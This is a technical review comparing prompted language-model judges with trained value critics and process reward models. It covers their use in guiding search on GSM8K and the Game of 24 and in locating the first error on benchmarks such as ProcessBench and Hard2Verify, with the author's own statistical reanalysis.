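In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023, revised 2024), Feng, Wan and colleagues ran the same search with a prompted judge and with a trained value function. They measured how often the final answers were correct on GSM8K and the Game of 24. The policy was LLaMA2-7B, an open Meta model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on correct solutions to the training problems.

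The critic was a separate copy of LLaMA2-7B with an added output that gives a number at every token. Feng and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from each of three versions of the policy, saved at different points in its fine-tuning. They removed duplicates and kept at most 51 solutions per problem, which gave up to about 380,000 solutions for GSM8K and 51,000 for the Game of 24. They labelled each solution 1 if its answer was right and −1 if it was wrong, and trained the critic to predict that label from every step. A score of v corresponds to a success probability of (v + 1)/2, so 0.2 means 60%.

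The prompted estimators were GPT-3.5 and the original LLaMA2-7B, with few-shot prompts like those in Tree of Thoughts. GPT-3.5 scored each state once, and LLaMA2-7B scored each state three times. The search kept one state per level and chose among up to six next steps on GSM8K and up to twenty on the Game of 24.

The test sets contained about 1,300 word problems and the 362 hardest games from a list of 1,362. The critic had trained on the 1,000 easier games, so it had to generalise to harder ones, and the results aren't comparable with those from Yao and colleagues' 100 games.

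| Task and policy | Prompted LLaMA | Prompted GPT-3.5 | Trained critic | Critic minus GPT-3.5 | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, tuned LLaMA | 37.4% | 45.8% | 52.5% | 6.7 points | 2.0 |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | not tested | 72.7% | 74.0% | 1.3 points | 1.7 |
| Game of 24, tuned LLaMA | 9.2% | 21.0% | 64.8% | 43.8 points | 3.3 |
| Game of 24, GPT-3.5 | not tested | 15.5% | 19.1% | 3.6 points | 2.8 |

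The last column isn't from the paper. It treats each problem as an independent trial and uses

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of problems. With the tuned policy, the gaps are 3.4 and 13 standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With GPT-3.5 as the policy, they are 0.7 and 1.3 standard errors, which is within noise. Repeated runs point the same way. Over three runs with the tuned policy and the critic, the standard deviation was 1.3 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on the Game of 24, about the size of the two small gaps.

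Feng and colleagues conclude that the critic dominates the prompted estimators in all settings. The figures support that claim for the tuned policy only.

A paired analysis, which compares results game by game, might have settled the doubtful cases. Both estimators were tested on the same 362 games, and the gap of 3.6 points is a net difference of 13 games. If the critic won 20 games that GPT-3.5 lost and lost 7 that it won, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors. If those counts were 40 and 27, it is about 1.6. The paper reports only totals, so readers can't tell which is closer to the truth. Keeping the result for every problem would make this analysis possible in future tests.

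Searching with prompted LLaMA's scores did no better than searching with no scorer. When Feng and colleagues sampled a single path through the same kind of tree, following only the policy's own probabilities, the tuned policy solved 37.9% of the GSM8K word problems and 9.7% of the Game of 24 puzzles. Training the same base model on outcomes, instead of prompting it, to score partial solutions raised accuracy by 15 points on GSM8K and 56 on the Game of 24. This is the study's clearest sign that training mattered, and not just the choice of model.

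### Why the policy made such a difference

The critic had learned from the tuned policy's own successes and failures, information that the prompted GPT-3.5 judge lacked. When GPT-3.5 wrote the steps, the critic was estimating the chances of success for a different model from the one it had learned from.

That can't be the whole explanation, particularly for the Game of 24. No policy can win from a dead state, so a critic that recognises dead states should help GPT-3.5 too. But GPT-3.5, which was also a weak proposer in Yao and colleagues' tests, probably proposed too few winning steps for either estimator to do well. On GSM8K, by contrast, GPT-3.5 solved nearly three quarters of the problems anyway, so the choice between steps may have affected the outcome less often.

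Feng and colleagues did not run two conditions that would have separated these explanations. A perfect scorer would have shown how many games were winnable from GPT-3.5's proposals, and a critic trained on GPT-3.5's solutions would have shown how much the mismatch hurt performance. In *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter value model trained on searches with a GPT-4o policy matched or beat prompted GPT-4o as the scorer on the Game of 24 with that same policy. This suggests that a small critic can help a large policy if it learns from that policy's states.

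Feng and colleagues also tested what happens when the policy improves. They used Monte Carlo tree search to generate new solutions to the GSM8K training problems, then trained a new policy and a new critic partly on those solutions:

| | Old critic | New critic |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 51.9% | 53.2% |
| New policy | 54.1% | 56.5% |

The new critic added 1.3 points with the old policy and 2.4 with the new one. An outdated old critic would explain the larger gain with the new policy, but a difference of about one point is too small to rely on when the standard deviations between runs are as high as 0.9. The old critic still worked with the new policy, so a modest policy update doesn't make a critic useless. *Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search* (2026) also keeps its value model fixed while the policy trains. It lists misranking by outdated values as a limitation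 and suggests monitoring the ranking of candidates to decide when to retrain the value model.

The prompted judge could have been stronger. GPT-3.5 gave one reply per state, and if that reply was one of three verdicts, many of the twenty candidates in a game must have tied. In Koh and colleagues' web tasks, scoring each state twenty times instead of once raised success by 8.5 points. A gain of that size would close the 6.7-point gap on GSM8K but only a fifth of the gap on the Game of 24.

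### Training data and the budget for search

The critic guided the search less well when it was trained on fewer solutions. Feng and colleagues trained one GSM8K critic on 50 solutions per problem from the final version of the policy and another on 17. Search solved 52.7% of the test problems (standard deviation 0.8) with the 50-solution critic and 50.0% (standard deviation 0.3) with the 17-solution critic. Both beat prompted GPT-3.5's 45.8%. Training on 17 solutions from each of three versions of the policy gave 52.5%, about the same as 50 from the final version alone, so the variety made no visible difference.

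The amount of data had no such effect on ranking finished solutions. Feng and colleagues trained a second scorer, an *outcome reward model*, to judge complete solutions, and used it to weight a vote among ten samples. The vote scored 55.3% with the larger set and 55.5% with the smaller. Perhaps scoring an unfinished solution takes more data because there is no final answer to judge.

These votes also outperformed the search. To test whether the search was worth the computation it used, Feng and colleagues compared methods that generated similar numbers of tokens per problem.

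| Method | GSM8K | Tokens | Game of 24 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 41.4% | 98 | 12.7% | 76 |
| Several solutions, majority vote | 46.8% | 500 | 14.6% | 684 |
| Several solutions, vote weighted by the trained scorer | 52.3% | 500 | 50.6% | 684 |
| Search with the critic, one state per level | 52.5% | 485 | 64.8% | 369 |

On GSM8K, using a trained scorer on about five whole solutions worked as well as the search. On the Game of 24, the search was 14 points better and used just over half the tokens, probably because it could reject dead ends early.

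With more tokens, sampling whole solutions did better than beam search on both tasks. At about 10,000 tokens per word problem, 100 solutions with a weighted vote reached 62.7%, while a beam of 50 states reached 59.4%. On the Game of 24, at around 4,000 tokens, 50 whole solutions reached 78.5% and the beam reached 70.2%. The beam had too few candidates to choose from, because the tree never held more than twenty next steps for any state. Building ten new trees with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, using a similar number of tokens, raised success to 82.9%. These larger runs used one random seed each.

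The number of candidates also affects results at small budgets. On the Game of 24, a search that kept one state per level solved 43.2% of the games when limited to six next steps per state, 64.8% with twenty and 74.6% with fifty. Two estimators tested with different tree widths could therefore differ by 20 or 30 points in solve rate even if their scores were equally good.

Token counts don't include the critic's computation. On GSM8K, the search generated about half as many tokens as ten whole solutions but took 80% as long. In a separate timing, the policy wrote up to twenty next steps in 0.165 seconds, and the critic took 1.03 seconds to score them. Scoring time fell to 0.122 seconds when the policy and critic shared one network and the critic reused the policy's computation. Feng and colleagues describe their code as a prototype, so the exact ratio isn't general, but scoring clearly added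 to the search time.

The study covered three more tasks, none with a prompted estimator. On PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic problems, the tuned policy scored 48.8% alone and 94.4% when the critic guided the search. In chess endgames, the policy won 58.1% of games alone, 67.8% when it played the move the critic rated highest, and 96.9% with Monte Carlo tree search. These results show that a critic can guide a search, but not whether a prompted estimator would have guided it as well.

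The third task was to write replies, which a separate model rated. Choosing each token by the critic's score lowered the average rating from 0.32 to −1.30, while Monte Carlo tree search with the same critic raised it to 2.22. The ranking of two estimators could also depend on the search method, so a comparison made with one method may not hold for another.

Feng and colleagues used only models from 2023 or earlier, before reasoning models existed. They found that a prompted estimator couldn't match a small critic, but this may not hold for a prompted model that checks its own arithmetic at length.

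### Later comparisons with reasoning models

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest later test on partial solutions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote solutions to 100 competition-style problems from MATH, and a beam search used one of three scorers to choose which partial solutions to continue. All three scorers came from the same 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. One was only prompted, one was trained on 712,000 human step labels to output a score, and one was trained on 1,000 examples with about 8,000 step labels to write out its checks.

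The scorer trained to write out its checks did best, beating the prompted scorer and, by about five points, the trained scorer that gives only a number. With 100 problems, each success rate has a standard error of up to five points, so the order of the two trained scorers is uncertain. The scorers also had unequal budgets, since a written check could run to 8,192 tokens. Averaging four checks per state added more than five points.

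The prompted model was at a disadvantage partly because many of its replies contained no usable verdict. Khalifa and colleagues found that prompted reasoning models often repeated themselves until they ran out of space, or solved the problem afresh instead of judging the solution. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples removed most of these failures in most of the models. A larger prompted model, or one that retried after unusable replies, might have lost by less. The training labels recorded whether each step was correct, so the experiment doesn't test a critic trained on outcomes.

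In Zhou, Xu and colleagues' *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), the same beam search over mathematics and programming tasks used either PRMs or judges, which are language models that give their verdicts in words. The search wrote ten candidates per step and kept five. Zhou and colleagues measured the benefit as

h = (p − p_greedy) / (p_oracle − p_greedy),

where p is the success rate with the scorer, p_greedy the rate when the policy writes one solution by always taking the most likely token, and p_oracle the rate with perfect selection. The best PRM scored 0.195, the best of ten judges 0.138, and random selection −0.139. If the policy solved 60% of the problems alone and 85% with perfect selection, these scores would correspond to 64.9%, 63.5% and 56.5%.

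When the scorers ranked finished solutions, the order reversed, with the best judge averaging 0.177 and the best reward model 0.113, although these averages also included instruction-following tasks. Judges' performance seems to drop more than PRMs' when a solution is incomplete, which makes sense because none of these judges was designed for partial work. Most had been fine-tuned to judge finished responses, so they aren't strictly prompted estimators, and they weren't the long-reasoning models that came into use around the same time.

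Prompted reasoning models do better still on finished solutions. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compared them with trained scorers at similar total compute, using three policies and seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. The trained scorers chose among 64 solutions. The prompted models needed more compute per solution, so they chose among only eight, but they did as well or better, with a reported advantage of 4.3 to 6.6 points. Their lead was clearest on programming, where many of the trained scorers were at a disadvantage because they had been trained only on mathematics.

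Montgomery and colleagues found the opposite when they compared a trained 1.5-billion-parameter scorer with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning. At equal compute on AIME 2025, the smaller scorer combined with voting beat Heimdall until the budget exceeded the compute needed to generate about 35 solutions per problem. Heimdall was also trained as a verifier, so this is evidence about how much compute written checks use, not about prompting.

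The two studies are easier to reconcile once you account for voting. On AIME 2025, picking the solution that Montgomery and colleagues' small scorer rated highest out of 32 gave 60.8%, below the 66.6% from a plain majority vote. Combining scores and votes gave 69.1%. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute* used its trained scorers to pick the single highest-scoring solution out of 64, which is where the mistakes of a scorer that uses little compute do the most harm. A weighted vote might have narrowed the gap. However, AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 2.5-point gain from adding scores to the vote amounts to less than one problem.

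*Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a trained scorer with the policy's own judgement. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote up to 64 solutions to each competition problem. Either the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM or the model that wrote the solutions then scored them to select one. The PRM did worse than majority voting, while self-scoring improved accuracy, particularly with many samples. This fits the pattern in the LLaMA experiments, since the PRM had not been trained on these models' solutions.

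On hard problems, though, fewer than 10% of the solutions that the models approved were right, so a search that stops at the first approved solution would usually stop at a wrong one. A search that uses the scores only for ranking could still benefit. Suppose 2% of all solutions are right, and the model approves 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Only about 8% of the approved solutions would then be right, but that is about four times the share among all solutions.

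The choice of prompted model can decide the outcome of such a test. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), using the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM to choose among sampled solutions raised a Llama model's accuracy from 77% to 87%, while using a prompted Mistral-7B raised it by about one point. Mistral-7B is a general model from 2023 and the PRM was built from a model specialised in mathematics, so the nine-point difference is due to the base models as well as the training.

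None of these later studies compared a critic trained on the policy's own outcomes with a prompted reasoning model inside the same tree search. The results on finished solutions suggest that the prompted model would do far better than GPT-3.5 did in 2023. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that some of that improvement would disappear on partial solutions. A developer with a strong prompted model and a tuned policy can't tell from these results whether the prompted model or a trained critic would work better.

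## Evidence from finding errors in mathematical solutions

Researchers have compared prompted and trained scorers far more often at finding the first mistake in a written solution than at guiding a search. Finding the mistake is a simpler task, and every scorer reads the same solutions, so differences in policy, tree width or search budget can't affect the result. But the task measures whether steps are correct, whereas a search usually needs an estimate of value, so a good result is only indirect evidence that a scorer would guide a search well.

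### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of this kind, contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The problems come from GSM8K (400 solutions) and from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (1,000 each), the last two of which reach olympiad level. In each subset, half of the solutions have the right final answer.

Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, or recorded that there was none. They ignored later steps because it is debatable whether a step that follows from an error is correct. For example, if a solution finds x = 2 where x is really 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but uses a false number. Three experts read each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more read it until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of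 the solutions for lack of agreement. Even among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed only 48% of the time, so some labels on the hardest problems are probably wrong.

A scorer gets credit for a faulty solution only if it names the exact step, and for a sound one only if it reports no error. If its accuracy is a on faulty solutions and b on sound ones, its score is the harmonic mean

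F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

On GSM8K, for example, a prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct passed every error-free solution but found the error in only 15.5% of the faulty ones. Its F1 is 2 × 15.5 × 100 / 115.5 = 26.8, compared with an ordinary average of 57.8. A scorer that approved everything would get an ordinary average of 50 but an F1 of 0. The overall ProcessBench score is the average F1 across the four subsets.

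### Training against prompting at the same size

The first results, in December 2024, favoured prompting. The best published PRM in the test scored 42.1, against 61.9 for a prompted GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. But these scorers differ in much more than their method. A month later, the Qwen team's Zhang and colleagues trained several PRMs from the same models that Zheng and colleagues had prompted, which allowed a closer comparison.

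| Qwen2.5-Math model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, prompted | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| 7B, trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| 7B, trained on human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| 7B, trained on the Qwen team's larger set | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| 72B, prompted | 65.8 | 52.1 | 32.5 | 31.7 | 45.5 |
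| 72B, trained on the Qwen team's larger set | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

Training on the team's own dataset scored 54 points higher than prompting at 7 billion parameters and 33 points higher at 72 billion, even though each prompted score came from a majority vote over eight replies.

The choice of labels mattered greatly. Rollout labels, which count a step as good if a sampled continuation reaches the right answer, added nine points on average, but all of the gain came from the two easier subsets. On the two harder ones, the rollout-trained model did worse than the prompted one. Its training problems came only from GSM8K and MATH, but that can't fully explain the result, because the model trained on human labels for MATH problems alone did far better on olympiad problems.

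The prompted baseline in this table is also weak, because Qwen2.5-Math models specialise in solving problems and are poor judges. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2 when prompted, which cuts the advantage of training at that size from 33 points to 17. At 7 billion parameters, the general-purpose model scored 32.6, higher than the rollout-trained PRM. A developer should therefore compare a trained scorer with the best prompted model of the same size, which may not be the model the scorer was built from.

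The Qwen team also used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's verdicts to filter its rollout labels. The 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the filtered labels outscored the 72-billion-parameter judge by 12 points, so a prompted model's verdicts can be good training data even when the model is a mediocre judge.

### Prompted reasoning models

Feng and colleagues reported the opposite ranking in *Is PRM Necessary?* (May 2025). When prompted, DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5 and QwQ-32B scored 83.7, while the best trained PRM in the paper's table scored 78.3. Only o1-mini, also prompted, scored higher than those two models. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had used reinforcement learning to train both models to reach right answers, not to judge steps.

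QwQ-32B is less than half the size of the 72-billion-parameter PRM, so size doesn't explain its lead. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of QwQ's size from the same developer, scored 49.3. Among small models, though, the dedicated PRM still did better. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning scored 53.0, well above the prompted mathematics model's 19.9 but 20 points below the Qwen team's small PRM.

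The prompted models also used far more computation than a PRM, because they wrote out their reasoning, while a PRM only reads the solution and outputs numbers. Zheng and colleagues report that QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier version of QwQ, averaged 49.1 when it answered once, always taking the most likely token, and 71.5 with a vote over eight sampled replies. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the gain was under three points. Always taking the most likely token can trap a reasoning model in repetition, so part of QwQ's gain may come from avoiding unusable replies rather than from averaging out mistakes.

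### Solving and judging

If reinforcement learning on problem-solving also produces good judges, solving and judging should improve together during training. Feng and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on mathematics problems, with rewards only for right answers. Its accuracy and its ProcessBench score both rose. On GSM8K and MATH, judging improved sharply in the first 80 training steps, while accuracy climbed more slowly. Feng and colleagues conclude that the model learns to recognise valid reasoning before it can produce it reliably. But a base model hasn't learned to follow instructions well, so the early jump in judging may only mean that it learned to give its verdict in a usable form.

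They also looked for a link within a single model. For each ProcessBench problem, they recorded whether the model could solve it and whether it correctly judged the solution supplied with it. QwQ-32B's counts were:

| | Judged correctly | Judged incorrectly | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems it solved | 2,214 | 448 | 83% |
| Problems it didn't solve | 530 | 208 | 72% |

A chi-square test compares these counts with those expected if the two abilities were unrelated. QwQ-32B judged 2,744 of the 3,400 solutions correctly, or 80.7%. If there were no link, that rate would apply to both rows, and the top-left cell would be about 2,148 instead of 2,214. Summing (observed − expected)² / expected over the four cells gives about 48. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so it is unlikely to explain the link. The link is much stronger for Qwen2.5-32B, which judged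 solutions correctly for 73% of the problems it solved and 31% of the rest.

The test doesn't show that solving ability causes good judgement, because harder problems are harder both to solve and to check, which would produce the same pattern. Looking at one subset at a time removes some of this effect. The gap for QwQ-32B then ranges from 6 points on OlympiadBench to 19 on GSM8K, where the model failed to solve only 20 problems. On MATH the link was not statistically significant, but the model failed to solve only 27 problems there. Difficulty also varies within each subset, so it may explain some of the remaining gap.

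An experiment in the same paper gives better evidence of a causal link. Feng and colleagues showed each model its own solution to the problem before it judged another solution. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score rose from 45.1 to 63.9. The gain was 23 points on GSM8K, where the model solved 95% of the problems, but less than 2 on Omni-MATH, where it solved 40%. Having a solution to compare with evidently helps if that solution is usually right. The reasoning models did not improve, probably because they already work through the problem while judging. QwQ-32B went from 83.7 to 83.0 and DeepSeek-R1 from 83.5 to 81.1.

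A developer who has to use an ordinary model as a judge could therefore have it solve the problem first. But a reasoning model must do more than compare a solution with its own answer, since QwQ-32B still correctly judged 72% of the solutions to problems it couldn't solve.

### Trained scorers that reason first

Training can also be combined with written reasoning. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model to write an assessment, label every step and then predict whether the final answer was right. The training rewarded only that last prediction, so it needed only outcome labels, for about 3,200 solutions. The model's ProcessBench score was 60.3 with prompting alone and 85.2 after training.

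Some of that 25-point gain may not reflect better mathematics. The prompted model scored lower on GSM8K (52.1) than on the harder MATH (70.1), which suggests that it often failed to give its verdict in the required form or was too strict with simple solutions. But the written reasoning was essential. When Fan and colleagues trained a similar model, its score rose by 13.9 points with written reasoning and by 0.7 when it output only labels. Older methods that learn step scores from outcome labels without written reasoning reached at most 45.3, even with 197,000 solutions.

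Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, also trained a model to write an analysis before labelling each step. Their 14-billion-parameter version scored 75.8 in November 2026. These scores and the earlier ones give the following ranking:

| Scorer | Method | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | prompted | 87.9 |
| Fan and colleagues' 4B model | trained, reasons first | 85.2 |
| QwQ-32B | prompted | 83.7 |
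| DeepSeek-R1 | prompted | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | prompted | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | prompted | 79.3 |
| Qwen team's 72B PRM | trained, scores only | 78.3 |
| GPRM-14B | trained, reasons first | 75.8 |

The table shows that a small trained model can outscore much larger prompted ones, provided it reasons before it scores. Surprisingly, the two newest prompted models trail three reasoning models from 2024 and 2025. This doesn't show that prompted judges have stopped improving, because the newest two may have written less reasoning before answering, and the prompts may have differed between papers.

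Outcome training doesn't always improve step judgements. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, its predictions of whether the final answer was correct improved rapidly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. The model had apparently learned to predict the outcome without checking the steps carefully. For tool-using agents, the same training added only 5.4 points to the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy at finding the first error. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent can fail because it left out an action, in which case no step is clearly wrong.

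### Harder tests

*PRMBench* (2025) tests whether scorers detect subtler faults. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. It covers simplicity (no redundant steps or circular logic), soundness (such as consistency between steps) and sensitivity (such as detecting a missing condition or a misleading claim). The overall score combines the F1 scores for steps with faults and steps without them.

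Prompted and trained scorers were close on this test in 2025. GPT-4o scored 66.8 and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 scored 68.8, while the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 65.5 and Pala and colleagues' own PRM scored 67.7. The Qwen model matched GPT-4o on soundness and sensitivity and scored lower only on simplicity, with 52.1 against 59.7. This difference matters little for search, because a redundant step rarely makes the right answer harder to reach.

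GPRM-14B has since scored 74.6, but the lead of the newer trained models is hard to interpret because both GPRM and the model from Pala and colleagues used PRM800K, the human-labelled set. A language model created PRMBench's faulty solutions by inserting errors into correct solutions from PRM800K. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes every model trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench results.

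Hard2Verify is much harder. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, took 80 recent problems from olympiads and similar competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps of the 200 solutions that were kept. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a scorer can't simply check a number at the end. A step also fails if it lacks justification or relies on an earlier mistake. On finding the first error, the scores were far below those on ProcessBench:

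| Scorer | Method | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | prompted | – | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | prompted | 83.5 | 45.4 |
| Qwen team's 72B PRM | trained | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen team's 7B PRM | trained | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | prompted | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | prompted | 32.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | prompted | 58.0 | 2.5 |

These results support both earlier findings. A trained PRM beats a prompted ordinary model of the same size, and a strong prompted reasoning model beats the trained PRMs. DeepSeek-R1's eight-point lead over the larger PRM is uncertain because there are only 200 solutions, but GPT-5's 32-point lead is large enough to be clear.

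Weak scorers failed by approving nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B's F1 of 2.5 and ordinary average of 49.4 imply that it passed about 98% of the sound solutions and found the error in about 1% of the faulty ones. In a search, such a scorer would almost never prune a branch.

Longer reasoning helped much more than repeated sampling. When labelling every step, gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, scored 59.7 at its lowest reasoning setting and 70.9 at its highest. A majority vote over up to 16 replies at the lowest setting brought no meaningful gain. The wording of the task also mattered. Pandit and colleagues tried asking for a verdict on every step and taking the first rejected one, instead of asking directly for the first error. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6. A ten-point gap between two prompted models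 may therefore come from the prompt.

Small open models were still poor at finding errors in 2026. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) presents a method that changes how strict a model is by adjusting its internal activations. The method beat a vote over eight replies by 2.2 points with about a seventh of the computation, but an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model still scored only 33.4 on Hard2Verify.

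Pandit and colleagues also compared how well the three frontier models solved problems with how well they checked their own solutions. The share of steps a model judged correctly was usually higher than the share it had written correctly, which they take as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But a model can make the two shares equal just by approving every step, since it is then right about exactly the steps it wrote correctly. A higher share for checking means only that the model flagged more wrong steps than correct ones.

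### Why a good error-finder may not be a good value estimate

A critic trained on outcomes or rollouts learns to predict success, so ProcessBench tests it on a task it wasn't trained for, which is locating errors. Many solutions in the benchmark reach the right answer despite a faulty step, and the share rises steeply with difficulty. A finished solution with the right answer has a value of 1 even if a step is wrong, so a perfect value estimate would approve every such solution. The last column below is the best F1 that a scorer could achieve if it approved every solution with a right answer and located every other error perfectly.

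| Subset | Right-answer solutions with a faulty step | Best possible F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 98.3 |
| MATH | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 91.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | 86.1 |
| Omni-MATH | 259 of 500 (51.8%) | 79.4 |

On Omni-MATH, for instance, such a scorer would find 500 of the 759 errors (65.9%) and pass every error-free solution. Its F1 would therefore be 2 × 65.9 × 100 / (65.9 + 100) = 79.4.

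The rollout-trained 7-billion-parameter model behaves much like this hypothetical scorer when a solution contains a faulty step but reaches the right answer. Zhang and colleagues report that it located the faulty step in only 3.8% of such solutions, averaged over the four subsets, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels. It fails almost completely as a judge of steps in these solutions, but its approval of them is correct as an estimate of value.

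Still, the best possible scores average 88.8, so right answers with faulty steps can't account for a score of 28.9. Most of the loss must come from solutions with wrong answers, where the model flags the wrong step or none at all. Some of that loss also comes from the mismatch between estimating value and finding the first error. Value needn't fall at the first error, because the policy may be able to repair it, and it can fall earlier, at a correct step that doesn't help solve the problem. The twelve models that wrote the solutions also differ from the policy whose rollouts supplied the labels. The rest of the loss is presumably due to inaccuracy on hard problems. ProcessBench can't separate these causes, but a developer could do so by running rollouts from each step of its solutions and checking whether the critic's scores match the success rates.

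Results on choosing among finished solutions confirm that ProcessBench scores are a poor guide to usefulness. The PRM that the Qwen team trained on its own rollout labels, not Math-Shepherd's, was slightly better at this than the human-trained one, despite scoring 16 points lower on ProcessBench. Fan and colleagues found a similar mismatch when their scorers picked one of eight solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

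| 4B scorer | ProcessBench | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, prompted | 60.3 | 72.8% |
| Same model, trained on outcome labels | 85.2 | 73.3% |
| Ordinary model, trained on rollout labels | 61.7 | 69.2% |

A 25-point improvement in finding errors raised the accuracy of the selected answers by half a point, although perfect selection would have reached 78.1%. The first and third scorers were about equally good at finding errors, but the accuracy of their selected answers differed by 3.6 points.

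A comparison of two PRMs in a search gives weak evidence for the same conclusion. Pala and colleagues' PRM scored 69.5 on ProcessBench, four points below the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter model. But when each PRM chose the next step from the policy's candidates, Pala and colleagues' PRM did better, with 48.3% against 46.8%, a gap small enough to be chance.

On ProcessBench, prompted models also read the whole solution, including the steps after the error and the final answer, which wouldn't be available during a search. A standard PRM scores each step from only the text up to that point. GPRM's results suggest that the later steps help considerably, since the model named the wrong step in 37.6% of cases without them and 15.7% with them. To use GPRM in a step-by-step search, the policy must first complete every candidate, which adds much of the computation of a rollout. A prompted model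 can score an unfinished solution directly, but its ProcessBench score probably overstates how accurate it would be. A developer can measure the difference by cutting each ProcessBench solution off after a given step and asking the model whether the steps so far contain an error.

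## Evidence from logic and planning

Experts decided which steps were wrong in ProcessBench, and they often disagreed on hard problems. In formal logic and planning, a program can check each step against fixed rules. It can also use those rules to identify valid steps that don't lead to the goal, so a test can distinguish scorers that measure step correctness from those that measure something closer to value.

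### Valid steps that lead nowhere

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, introduced PrOntoQA, a set of computer-generated problems that ask whether a statement follows from a list of rules. In one problem of this kind, Sally is an insect and the question is whether Sally is not bony. Two rules apply to insects (they are six-legged, and they are arthropods), and two apply to arthropods (they are not bony, and they are protostomes). The proof goes from insect to arthropod to "not bony". A solver that remembers only the latest fact and picks at random among the rules that apply to it has a one in four chance of following this proof.

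| Latest fact | Valid step? | Can the proof be finished? | Value for the random solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally is an insect | given | yes | 1/4 |
| Sally is an arthropod | yes | yes | 1/2 |
| Sally is six-legged | yes | no | 0 |
| Sally is a protostome | yes | no | 0 |
| Sally is bony | no | no | 0 |

A perfect checker of step correctness rejects only the last row. It scores the arthropod step and the six-legged one the same, and after "protostome" it would approve three more valid steps (invertebrate, animal, multicellular) that get no closer to the answer. A solver that keeps every earlier fact could go back to "Sally is an insect", so the wrong turn would add only a few steps.

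Saparov and He found that GPT-3 and InstructGPT, two early OpenAI models, usually made valid individual deductions. But the models had difficulty exploring the options when several valid steps were available, and checking each step for errors doesn't help with that.

### Finding the first error in BIG-Bench Mistake

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested error-finding outside mathematics with the BIG-Bench Mistake dataset. It contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model, to five kinds of task: sorting words, tracking objects as they change hands, ordering items from clues (logical deduction), multistep arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order (Dyck languages). People without special training marked the first mistake in solutions to the first four tasks, and they agreed almost perfectly.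 A program marked most of the bracket solutions.

In logical deduction, too, a solution with a mistake can still reach the right answer. Of the 300 solutions, 45 have the right answer but only six are free of mistakes, so at least 39 of the correct answers come from solutions with a faulty step.

Tyen and colleagues prompted five models in three ways, with three worked examples each time. The model either read the whole solution and named the faulty step, or judged each step in turn from the text up to that point, with or without written reasoning. Judging step by step is closer to what a search needs. GPT-4 did best overall:

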